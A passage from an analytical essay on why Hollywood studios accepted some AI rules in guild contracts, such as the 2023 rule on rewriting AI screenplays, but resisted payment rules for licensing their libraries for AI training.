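The AI draft is the clearest exception. In May 2023, Bloomberg Law reported that AI was still years away from threatening screenwriters' jobs. By September, the studios had accepted a rule that made rewriting an AI screenplay as expensive as commissioning an original one. They had been reluctant, but they needed to end a strike. They may also have thought the rule would cost them little, because few studios expected to film an AI screenplay soon.

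Novelty was probably not the main obstacle to a payment rule for training licences. Lionsgate and Disney had already announced deals with AI companies by 2026. If novelty had been the main obstacle, the writers should have had a better chance of winning a payment rule that year than in 2023, but they got a right to notice instead.

The studios have also resisted limits on digital methods they have used for years, so they can object to some rules because the technology is not yet in use and to others because it is already common. The actors' replica rules exempt some familiar effects, and all three guilds' definitions of generative AI exclude older tools.

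For the training licence, a simpler explanation is that the studios had the same reason to take the same position with all three guilds, however different their members' work and legal rights were. Studios own large libraries of films and scripts, and a duty to obtain consent or share the income would make those libraries harder to sell to AI companies. The captain's replica affects a few days' pay on one film, but a general rule on training could affect the value of almost everything a studio owns.
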